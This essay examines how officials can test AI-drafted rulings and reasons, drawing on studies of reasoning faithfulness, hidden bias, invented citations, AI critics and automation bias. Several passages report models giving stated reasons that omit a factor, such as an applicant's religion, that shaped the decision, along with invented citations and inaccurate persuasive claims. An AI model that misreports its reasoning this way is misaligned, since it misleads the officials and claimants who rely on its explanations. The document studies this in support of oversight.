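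Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a marked sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would change the marked one. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant scored 48 percent. Taking longer did not help, nor did a science background or frequent use of AI. Even on the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40 percent of the time.

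One problem in the test concerns a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence, which gives the length of each sprint, depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", a remark that contains no information. Most readers would expect the marked sentence to depend on the one that restates the problem.

The example also shows a limit of the study. Without that remark, the model may have set out the same working in a different order and reached the same total. Levy and colleagues did not test whether readers understood why the model reached its final answer, and they used only easy arithmetic. They found that a reader's sense of which sentence led to which is a poor guide to how a model generates text. The referee can therefore use her crossing-out exercise to examine the argument on the page, but she should not treat it as an account of how the model produced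 that argument.

Developers can do little to help her check whether an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues, whose team includes a Google DeepMind researcher, wrote in 2026 that developers have few tools for testing this. They quote the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic acknowledged that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Their own method gave similar results for reasoning text and for the explanations that users see. But it measures an average, and they caution that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. They also leave open what happens when a model has an incentive to misreport its reasoning.

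### Whether an unfaithful reason does harm

A referee might reply that none of this matters once she has checked that the evidence and the law support the ruling. Herrewijnen and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. Their example is a system that presents the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leaves the decision to the doctor. But they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

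Both positions can be right, depending on how much discretion the decision involves. If a benefit has a fixed income limit and the referee has confirmed the claimant's income, the law allows only one answer, and a hidden factor cannot have made it wrong. But if an employer cuts a worker's week from 38 hours to 31, careful referees might disagree about whether the cut is large. If the system classifies such cuts as large more often for some groups of workers than for others, a referee who checks each draft carefully could still approve them all.

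In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found that a model's stated reasons can omit a factor that affected its decision. They made paired versions of 2,500 synthetic loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A loan officer who saw only one version would have had no reason to object, because the inconsistency shows only when the two are compared.

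The researchers tested seven models on loans, hiring and university admissions. In hiring, some models favoured women, or applicants whose names or other details suggested that they were Black, by about 3 to 5 points without citing sex or race as a reason. The evidence is limited because much of the data was synthetic, and the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero for about a third of the biases the researchers detected. Models also often cited such factors openly, and the researchers did not count those cases as hidden. The religion result is statistically strong, however. A bias of that size would give one group 37 extra approvals per thousand applications, which could matter to a public body, but an official reading forty files in an afternoon would probably not notice it.

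*AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, an opinion essay in The Regulatory Review, compares the problem of AI explanations to pretext, the term in American administrative law for a stated reason that conceals the real one. The US Supreme Court has warned agencies not to rely on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider. The essay argues that if a system uses such a factor and an agency relies on the system's recommendation, the agency has relied on the factor too, even though it had no way of knowing. It gives the example of an Amazon recruitment model that penalised CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon tried to remove the bias but abandoned the project because it could not guarantee that none remained.

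The comparison with pretext is useful but incomplete. With pretext, somebody usually knows the real reason and hides it, and a challenger may find a memo or a witness. When an AI writes the reason, the referee can sign it in good faith and swear truthfully that religion played no part in her thinking, even though religion may have influenced which borderline claimants received a favourable draft.

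### Caputo's reply about human officials

Caputo points out that human reasoning is opaque too. He cites psychological research showing that people often cannot accurately report what influenced their judgments and commonly construct explanations afterwards. When a claims examiner denies a disability application, nobody can confirm that her stated reasons match the thinking that produced the denial, and she may not know herself. Requiring officials to write down their reasons holds them to account for their stated reasoning, which may not be how they reached the decision.

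This defeats any argument that assumes human-written reasons are faithful. Courts have never had access to an official's mind, and The Regulatory Review accepts that they check the agency's procedures instead. But it argues that courts should not extend the same tolerance to AI, because government can do without a particular piece of software but not without fallible people. Human staff also take oaths, and whistleblower protections allow them to speak up when a stated reason is false. The whistleblower point is stronger, because a colleague who overhears the real reason for a decision can report it, whereas nobody can overhear a hidden factor inside a model.

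AI and human adjudicators also differ in scale. Caputo observes that correcting one biased adjudicator among thousands does little for the system as a whole, whereas correcting an algorithm affects every case it handles. But an undetected bias in the algorithm also affects every case. Human referees' biases vary, so a claimant who loses before one referee may win before another on appeal. If the agency uses the same model for the first decision and the appeal, she may face the same bias twice. Caputo concedes that pretext problems are "perhaps worsened in the AI case".

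Caputo's reply is strongest on what an agency can test. An agency can run an AI system on thousands of files and then again with the claimant's religion changed, but it can't test a referee this way because the referee would remember the first decision. Caputo recommends comparing a system's stated reasons for a decision with its behaviour in similar cases. He also hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an output, will eventually let overseers see signs of pretext directly, though he describes the field as young.

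The opacity of human decision-makers therefore gives an agency a reason to prefer AI only if it runs these tests. Without them, it would replace many opaque decision-makers with one. The referee cannot run the tests herself, because the pattern appears only across many files, but her agency can. The commercial secrecy that The Regulatory Review describes need not prevent this, because the method Arcuschin and colleagues used requires only the system's inputs and outputs. The agency could apply it to past files without seeing the vendor's code or training data, and should start with findings that leave room for judgment, such as whether a cut in hours was large.

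## Testing the reason against evidence and law

A referee deciding a single appeal can still find out whether the draft is right about this worker. The six tests below are a working method for doing so and are not legally required.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace every fact to its source | Invented or misread facts | Facts the draft leaves out, and sources that are themselves wrong | Little if the draft gives page references, much more if it doesn't |
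| Open every authority and confirm that it supports the point | Invented cases, and real ones about something else | Authorities the draft should have cited | Minutes for each authority, and some legal knowledge |
| Search the file for evidence the draft omits | Contrary evidence that is already in the file | Evidence that nobody put in the file | Grows with the length of the file |
| Change one fact and ask whether the conclusion should change | Misapplied rules, and time wasted on facts that don't matter | Errors in the facts themselves | A few minutes of thought |
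| Write the best case for the opposite result | One-sided weighing and unanswered arguments | Evidence the official hasn't found | Skill, and perhaps half a page of writing |
| Reach a view before reading the draft | The pull of the draft's conclusion | The official's own mistakes | Up to most of the time the draft was meant to save |

Reaching a view comes last in the table because it can take the most work, but an official who chooses to do it must do so before opening the draft.

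### Running the tests on the unemployment draft

The draft denies benefits to the worker whose week fell from 38 hours to 22, because she "never raised it" with her employer. The referee starts by tracing the draft's facts to their sources. A work schedule confirms the cut, and the worker's testimony confirms why she left. The draft gives no page reference for "never raised it." The referee can see from this that the finding lacks support, but she may not find the email. If the employer had testified that nobody complained, the referee could have traced the finding to that testimony, marked it as supported and moved on.

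Reading the cited appeal shows that the draft misuses it. The worker in that appeal resigned over a change in shift times, with no cut in hours. Software that only checks whether citations are real would miss this, because the case exists and the draft reports its outcome correctly. The duty to complain first may apply to cuts in hours as well as changes in shift times, but the draft would have to include an argument for that. Either way, no earlier appeal could show what the worker in the current case told her manager.

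The referee learns of the email by searching the file for omitted evidence. Searching the transcript for "email" takes seconds and works here. It would have failed if the worker had said that she "wrote to" her manager, so reading her whole testimony is safer. The transcript only mentions the email, so the referee still has to ask for the email itself.

The referee can tell whether the worker's email is worth checking by changing one fact at a time and asking whether the result would change. If the email asked for the old hours back, the worker wins as long as the cut was large, so the referee shouldn't sign the denial before she knows what it said. If the employer had cut the week only from 38 hours to 36, the worker would probably lose whatever her email said. If she had worked for a hotel instead of a shop, the result should be the same. The referee needs only the rule for this test because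 she is asking what the law requires, unlike a technician who reruns the system on an altered file.

Next the referee writes out the worker's case. The employer cut her hours by 42 percent, she wrote to her manager about it before she resigned, and the rule doesn't say how a worker must raise a cut. Writing this down leads the referee to ask when the worker sent the email, a question that the search did not bring up. A complaint sent after she resigned would come too late. The exercise can mislead, because a skilled writer can make a weak claim sound strong, so the referee should also write down the employer's answer.

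Reaching a view first would have helped most at the hearing. If the referee had noted the size of the cut, whether the worker raised it and what evidence was missing, she might have asked about the email while the worker was still in the room. Such a note takes a few minutes, but writing full reasons first would use up most of the time saved. If she had missed the email at the hearing, her early view could have been as wrong as the draft.

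Few cases need all six tests. For a refusal based on a fixed income limit, it is usually enough to trace the figure and look up the rule. Nevada's DETR expects a check to take 10 to 30 minutes. Whether the good-cause appeal can be checked in that time depends mostly on the length of the file.

### Invented articles in a federal grant policy

A dispute over teen pregnancy grants shows what can happen when an agency's published reasons fail several of these tests. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued two notices inviting applications. The notices required programmes to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how the body functions when healthy. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all existing grants. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued, and on 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked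 the new policy.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) in *Hennepin County v. HHS* gives his reasons. The plaintiffs had filed a declaration about seven articles that the notices cited. Five of them "could not be found as cited". Two seemed to be invented, and the other three had not appeared in the journals named, although other journals had published articles with similar titles. A hurried official who searched for one of those three titles might have found the similar article and stopped checking.

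Cooper wrote that some of the studies appeared not to exist or not to support the point they were cited for, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that HHS had used AI. The counts come from the plaintiffs' side. HHS had said little on the merits, arguing that it could not discuss them fully so quickly.

The citations take up a few lines of a 61-page opinion. Cooper held that the policy was probably arbitrary and capricious, the American legal standard for agency action that is unreasonable or unexplained. Most of his grounds concerned what the notices left out. The notices did not address the weak evidence for abstinence-only teaching, made large changes to the programme without acknowledging them, and used terms too vague for grant recipients to follow. HHS also justified new rights for parents by citing *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a real Supreme Court decision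 about schools, without explaining why it was relevant to programmes that also run outside schools. The unemployment draft had the same fault in its use of the shift-time precedent.

Replacing the five bad citations with good ones would therefore have left most of the policy's weaknesses in place. HHS could not repair them in court either. Its lawyer told Judge Cooper that not all programming had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper refused to rely on this because courts review only the reasons an agency gave when it acted, which is why an official has to test a reason before adopting it.

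The ruling is preliminary. Cooper warned that his "tentative conclusions" might not hold once he had the full record, and he did not order HHS to restore the cancelled grants. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows no later ruling through 16 September. On 25 September, NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reported that a decision on reinstating the grants was still pending. Hennepin County has since challenged an $86 million HHS contract, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Diverting $86M in Teen Pregnancy Prevention Funds* describes this as a separate procurement dispute.

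### Why invented citations are the easy case

South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in late April 2026. According to iAfrica, a civil rights group had found that AI had invented at least six of the 67 sources in the draft's bibliography. The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included "without proper verification".

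A spot check might not have caught the faulty sources in the South African policy. An official who checked ten of its 67 sources at random would have had a 36 percent chance of missing all six faulty ones. Researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in a 2025 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a random sample of ten would have missed them all 58 percent of the time. Checking all 67 South African sources would have taken less than three and a half hours at three minutes each.

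Checking citations takes little effort or judgment. Each citation is visible on the page, and a checker can find out whether the source exists without assessing the merits of the policy. People outside the government can do this too. In Australia, academics pointed out false references in a report that the consultancy Deloitte had written for a government department, and Deloitte later refunded part of its fee.

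Publicly known AI failures are probably a poor guide to which errors are most common. Anyone with a search engine can expose an invented article, but only someone with the claimant's file can notice that a ruling ignores an email.

Omissions are harder to check because the official can't be sure when to stop looking. Once she has checked 67 sources, she is finished, but if she reads 200 pages without finding a complaint to the employer, she may have missed it.

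Wrong weighing of the evidence is even harder to catch. Imagine that the draft had quoted the worker's email, which said "this new schedule is difficult for me", and concluded that the message was too vague to count as bringing up the cut. The denial might still be wrong even if every fact traced to a source, every authority was sound and nothing was left out. No document contains the right answer. The referee could compare the denial with the best case for the worker, or with a view she had formed earlier, but both depend on her own judgment, and another careful referee might disagree.

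Better citation checking could make the remaining errors harder to notice. In the Quebec arbitration, the judge inferred from the invented cases that the arbitrator had used AI and had not reviewed the result. An equally unreviewed decision that cited real cases would have given the judge much less evidence of the problem. An agency should buy software that confirms citations exist, but it shouldn't count a clean report as evidence that an official has tested the reason.

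### Using a second AI system as a critic

An agency could ask another AI system to do some of this testing. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how well such systems find mistakes in scientific papers. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and had 12 AI reviewers check the papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. They were false statements of what a cited paper had found, wrong numbers, faulty mathematics and general problems, such as an abstract that contradicted the body of the paper.

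The best AI reviewers found most of the errors. Skepthical, which the researchers built themselves, caught 71 percent in astrophysics and 77 percent in machine learning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given nearly 6,000 words of instructions, caught 61 percent in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning. When the researchers gave three leading models only a one-sentence request for a referee's report, the share of astrophysics errors caught ranged from 12 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 61 percent for GPT-5.5. A note in a decision record that "a second AI checked the draft" is therefore of little use unless it states which model was used and what instructions it was given.

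Citation errors in astrophysics were the hardest to catch. Skepthical, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, found 47 percent of these errors, and no other system found more than 27 percent. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, could also have fetched the papers, but the logs show that it never did. Even when a planted error reversed the cited paper's conclusion, the ten stronger reviewers caught it only 24 percent of the time on average.

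Requiring models to retrieve sources gave no advantage in machine learning, which the researchers attribute to the models having already learned that literature well. No model can have learned a claimant's transcript in advance, so an agency should require its critic to open the source for every finding and quote the passage. A model that is only allowed to open the source may not do so.

Among general problems, the subtle errors included typos, while the next grade up included invented evidence and results that didn't match the methods. The stronger reviewers caught 54 percent of the subtle errors in astrophysics but only 41 percent of the more serious ones. In machine learning, the figures were 71 and 45 percent. The samples are small and the researchers found no statistically reliable trend with severity here, so the differences may be due to chance. Still, they give an agency a reason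 not to assume that a critic that corrects typos will also catch more serious errors.

False objections were fairly rare. On the 15 astrophysics papers without planted errors, Skepthical raised 106 objections, and the researchers' automated judges classed three of them (2.8 percent) as clearly false. The study doesn't report the false alarm rate an official would want to know, which is the share of sound drafts that a reviewer wrongly rejects. About seven objections per paper is also a lot to read, even when most are reasonable. Skepthical took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41 per paper, so the official's time would be the larger expense for an agency.

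The models' instructions affect this burden. A shorter, 471-word prompt gave most of the gain in detection, but in astrophysics 17 to 27 percent of the single models' objections were then clearly false, compared with 3 to 6 percent under the long instructions. Many of the false objections were about mathematics, so an official who uses a critic on a penalty calculation should expect to recheck the critic's arithmetic.

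There are good reasons not to apply the detection figures to benefit appeals. AI systems both planted the errors and judged whether the reviewers had found them, with a human check on only one paper. The papers were at most 20 pages long. Most importantly, Zubeldia and colleagues tested only errors that someone can locate and confirm. They left out missing controls and questions of interpretation, which are the closest scientific equivalents to omitting evidence and weighing it wrongly.

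In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families' cases stayed open so long. They compared caseworkers' notes with the goals in each family's plan, using Llama 3.1, a language model that can run on local computers, and a tool that sorts text by topic. The tools could signal progress and departures from the plan, but they failed to detect case trajectories that take a social worker's judgment to recognise, which is where the staff would have wanted help. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better, and the task was not a search for omitted evidence. Still, an AI critic that can find every mention of an email may be unable to identify which email matters.

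### When the drafter and the critic make the same mistake

A second system adds most where it misses different errors from the first. If two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and r is the correlation between their results, then:

Share both miss = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

In astrophysics, Skepthical missed 29 percent of the planted errors, and Claude Code with the long instructions missed 39 percent. If their misses were unrelated, about 11 percent of the errors would be missed by both. Zubeldia and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.27 between the misses, which raises that share to about 17 percent, still much lower than the 29 percent Skepthical missed alone. For errors in citations and numbers, the correlation was close to zero, so the two systems were nearly independent checks.

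This is encouraging for an agency that can use two critics, but it doesn't measure how often a critic misses the same errors as the system that wrote the draft. A model that does both jobs may miss the same line of the transcript twice. The models in Rastogi's experiments often marked a fact as missing when it was there, and a critic could make that mistake as easily as a drafter. Choosing a critic from a different developer should reduce the risk, though models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes.

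Two different models can also make the same error because they read the same incomplete material. If Utah's intake tool omits a question, no critic can find the claimant's answer. An agency creates the same problem on a smaller scale when it gives the critic only the draft and a summary. The critic can then check that the draft is consistent, but it can't discover the email. It needs the transcript and the original documents, preferably before it sees the draft's conclusion.

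The benchmark tested AI reviewers on their own, so it doesn't show how much an official would gain from using one. She might dismiss a correct objection. She might also search less carefully when the reviewer raises no objections, and so miss the same problems the reviewer missed. The same uncertainty applies to debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides between them. Debate could give the referee a ready-made case for the worker, but she would still have to judge whether the evidence supported the better argument.

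A critic's silence is weaker evidence that a draft is sound when the errors are of a kind the critic often misses. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, the most that Nevada's contract allowed, and that the critic never objects to a sound one. If the critic caught 70 of the wrong drafts, 30 of the 930 it passed would be wrong, or about 3 percent. If most of the errors were omissions and it caught only 20, 80 of the 980 it passed would be wrong, or about 8 percent, which is only slightly below the 10 percent error rate before the critic's review.

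A referee can get more from a critic by giving it a narrow task. She could ask it to list every passage in the transcript about contact between the worker and her manager, with page numbers and without an opinion on who should win. She can then read those pages herself, along with the rest of the worker's testimony in case the list is incomplete.

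## Why officials accept wrong reasons

A referee who has the transcript and knows how to test a draft may still sign one that is wrong. In experiments on overreliance, researchers give participants AI advice they know is partly wrong, then count how often participants follow it. Most participants have been students or paid online volunteers, so the results are only a rough guide to what a referee would do.

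### Explanations on law-school admission questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles reading a draft ruling. Eighty university students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and earned money for each correct answer. The researchers chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 got six right and four wrong.

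Each group of 20 students saw a different kind of help. The researchers measured how often students agreed with the AI when it was right and how often they chose the correct option when it was wrong.

| What the students saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and an explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
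| The answer and an explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

A supporter of officials using AI-written reasons can point out that the AI's explanations improved both measures. If the explanations had only made students more trusting, students would also have accepted more of the wrong answers. The students who saw the explanations were also the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60 percent. A sceptic can reply that this group failed to correct 42 of the 80 wrong answers it saw. In some of those 42 cases, a student may have noticed the error but picked another wrong option.

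Both readings are fair, and whether a reader can catch an error depends partly on its type. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can find the flaw in a bad explanation by rereading the question. In the invented unemployment appeal, the email that casts doubt on "she never raised it" is in the transcript, so an official can't find it by rereading the draft.

Whether review improves decisions also depends on how good the tool is. Suppose the tool is right in a share p of cases, and reviewers accept a share a of its right drafts and correct a share c of its wrong ones. Then:

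Accuracy after review = p × a + (1 − p) × c

For the students who read the AI's explanations, this gives 72.5 percent, above the AI's 60. But if they had performed the same way with a tool that was right 90 percent of the time, the minimum in Nevada's contract, their accuracy would have been only 85 percent. Out of 1,000 drafts, they would have corrected about 48 of the 100 wrong ones and made about 97 of the 900 right ones wrong. At these rates, reviewing drafts is more accurate than signing them all only if the tool is right less than about 81 percent of the time.

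The rates would probably change in practice, because people tend to trust a better tool more and a referee who doubts a draft can check the file before changing it. Still, an agency that counts only the errors its officials catch could miss the harm they do by rejecting sound drafts.

### Puzzles, predictions and fact-checking

The benefit of explanations disappeared when Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles, in which a person works out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They gave 100 students ten puzzles each, and the AI was again right on six. Students without AI scored 24.6 percent, while the groups with AI scored between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. No form of help raised scores significantly more than the AI's answer alone. Students who read the AI's explanations corrected only 16.2 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw probabilities, but the differences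 between groups were not statistically significant.

Cohen and colleagues cannot say why the tasks gave different results. One possible reason is that shapes are awkward to explain in words. Another is that the puzzle explanations came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since a ruling consists of words, the LSAT result is probably the better guide to how referees would respond.

In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone and could then change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer, then fell slightly to 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81. So if a referee feels that a draft now makes sense, that is weak evidence that the draft is right.

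*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written analyses of predictions about people. In one task, 134 online participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In another, 150 participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A statistical model recommended an answer and was right 76 percent of the time on income and 62 percent on reoffending. GPT-4 then wrote a short comment on each fact in the person's profile, such as education or the criminal charge. Some participants saw all the comments at once, some saw them one at a time, and some saw none. The comments did not significantly change participants' accuracy or their overreliance on the model.

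The prompt may partly explain this. The researchers told GPT-4 that the study aimed to increase trust in AI advice, and instructed it to explain how each fact could support the recommendation. An official who receives a recommendation with a rationale is in a similar position, because the text argues for one outcome.

Li and colleagues then wrote software to choose which comments each person saw. It predicted what the person would decide alone, combined this with the model's recommendation to estimate the right answer, and chose comments likely to move the person towards that answer. When the model's recommendation was wrong, only 21 percent of the comments shown supported it in the income task, and 37 percent in the reoffending task. Among 844 new participants, overreliance fell significantly in both tasks. In the income task, participants were also significantly more accurate than people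 who saw the recommendation alone, but in the reoffending task they were not.

This supports showing officials the evidence against a draft, as the referee does for herself when she writes out the worker's best case. The software itself would be a poor fit for a tribunal because it steers people towards an answer it has already selected. Li and colleagues also warn that someone could use the same method to make decisions harsher on a particular group.

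Agencies could also put the sources next to the draft. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 online participants judged AI verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which were wrong. Everyone could open two source documents for each claim. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read neither. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right, but the type of explanation made no difference to how much they relied on it. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

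Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how many more errors people caught by having them. The documents were also short and one click away. A referee with a 200-page transcript would need a link from each finding to the page that supports it.

### How little is known about real officials

Researchers were studying this problem long before language models existed. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) defines automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion as relying on it less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in settings such as aviation found that people both overlooked problems an automated system had failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. A referee reviewing the unemployment draft could likewise miss the email or rely on the precedent about shift times.

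Later work cast doubt on the idea that people generally defer to machines. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. However, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern researchers call selective adherence. A further experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern, so it is uncertain how far it applies to officials.

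Experiments with people who do this kind of work are rare. Nava, which built a chatbot to help caseworkers with benefits rules, describes a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers. They came from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, so they advised claimants and did not decide claims. Without the chatbot's suggestions, they answered 49 percent of a set of difficult questions correctly. With suggestions that were 96 to 100 percent accurate, they answered about 76 percent correctly, an increase of 27 percentage points. Their remaining errors came mostly from not following the suggestions. Incorrect suggestions lowered their accuracy. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* puts the average improvement at 40 percent, with the largest gains in the most difficult client scenarios.

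*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports a more hopeful result from real decisions. Staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk-scoring tool when the displayed score was wrong. But they saw a number, so they did not have to resist a written argument.

The evidence on judges is less encouraging. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites a finding that 90 percent of judges do worse than an algorithm when they override it. *Your Honor* (Conzo, 2026) describes a field study of American judges finding that algorithms do not always make decisions more objective and consistent. Both findings concern predictions about defendants, not draft rulings.

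No published experiment appears to have had tribunal members or benefits referees review AI-written rulings that contain known errors. On legal work more generally, Williams (2026) writes in *From Process to Evidence* that there is little research on how often AI tools fail at legal tasks, how badly they fail, or how easily the failures can be detected, and that judges have to improvise their own tests.

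The legal scholar Ben Green drew a stronger conclusion before most of these experiments took place. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do the oversight those policies expect. The newer results are more mixed, since the LSAT students corrected nearly half of the errors and the hotline staff resisted some wrong scores. But Green's proposal doesn't depend on his stronger claim. He would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and none of these experiments could provide that evidence for Nevada's referees.

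Officials also make many mistakes without AI. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites estimates that 44 percent of food stamp denials are incorrect. An agency should compare the error rate of AI-assisted decisions with its existing error rate, since no process is free of mistakes.

### Whether better writing hides errors

Lawyers who use AI report that its mistakes can be hard to notice when the text is plausible. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that legal research tools produce text that "sounds reasonable" but cite cases that do not support it. Other defenders in the study found misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

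A system's stated confidence may not help the reader spot errors either. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law. Meta AI made high-confidence errors in 31.7 percent of the cases, often by applying rules that an amendment had replaced, and rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. ChatGPT made such errors in 6.7 percent.

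*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of how persuasive AI text can be in politics. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it in a text chat with an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared in advance. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale.

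The AI's advantage seems to have come more from how much it wrote than from its style. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and no longer outperformed debaters who had received extra coaching. The unrestricted AI also used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders. On this evidence, a long draft with many supporting points may be harder to resist than a short one, even if the short one is better written.

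Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones.

These people were discussing politics, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. They had no case file to consult and no duty to get the answer right, so a referee may be harder to mislead. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This fading would not help the worker in the unemployment appeal, because the referee signs the ruling soon after reading it.

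Shorter drafts are an obvious remedy. Limiting the AI to human length and speed reduced its effect on opinions by 4.2 points, but nobody has shown that a similar limit would help officials catch errors. An agency could still ask the AI for only the findings the outcome depends on, each with a page reference. In the unemployment draft, that would remove the line about hardship and give the referee more time to check the claim that "she never raised it".

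### Missing knowledge and too little time

An official who doesn't know a rule may not notice when a draft misstates it. Subject knowledge offers some protection, but perhaps less than managers hope. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

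Training is the usual remedy, but the evidence for it is thin. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so training may not explain the gap. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the cadets seemed no more willing than the public to follow correct advice. A course that only teaches officials to be suspicious could lead them to reject more drafts that are sound.

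Warning people about penalties does not replace teaching them to check what AI writes. John and colleagues found that 81.6 percent of the law students they surveyed knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court could lead to contempt proceedings, but 71.1 percent had no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

Time pressure can make even a knowledgeable official careless. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure appeared to increase overreliance, and *Computer Says No* (2021) cites evidence that lowering the mental load on operators reduces automation bias. A referee with a full day of hearings faces both time pressure and a heavy mental load.

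Some designers have tried to slow people down with cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make users think before they accept advice, for example by delaying the AI's answer. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites a 2021 experiment which found that such features can reduce overreliance. That experiment predates today's AI-written rulings. The referee also learns nothing more about the case during a pause unless she uses it to open the file.

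The question officials are asked may matter as much as the time they have to answer it. *Show me the evidence* first piloted its task with no time limit and asked whether each claim was true. People often read the evidence and ignored the AI. To study reactions to the AI, the paper added a five-minute limit and asked whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. Participants then paid more attention to the AI. Only five people took part, and both changes were made at once, so this is weak evidence. But an agency could easily ask its referees "Did she have good cause to quit?" instead of "Do you approve this draft?"

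### Anchoring on the draft

Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on later judgment. Thomson Reuters' *invisible judgments* describes a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which anchoring, framing and other biases influenced decisions in ways that could produce errors. Judicial experience evidently doesn't remove these biases. A draft ruling may anchor judgment more strongly than an arbitrary number does, because it comes with an argument.

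Deciding first should weaken the anchor, and students did so in the small puzzle experiment. When the AI disagreed with a student's first answer, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time, and the most confident 35.9 percent. Keeping a first answer helps only if it was right. When the AI was wrong in these disagreements, students ended up with the correct answer about a third of the time. When the AI was right, about a third of their final answers were still wrong.

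All 27 students answered first, so the experiment had no comparison group and couldn't measure how many errors the practice prevents. A short note at the hearing is still worth the few minutes it takes, but it doesn't prove that the referee judged the draft independently.

### When errors are rare

The AI was wrong on 40 percent of the LSAT questions and on half of the claims in the fact-checking study, so participants met errors often enough to stay alert. If a tool were right 99 percent of the time, a referee would have an 82 percent chance of seeing 20 sound drafts in a row, and she could easily conclude that checking is a waste of time. None of these experiments measures how carefully people check after a long run of sound drafts, so their results may overstate how many errors officials would catch with a good tool.

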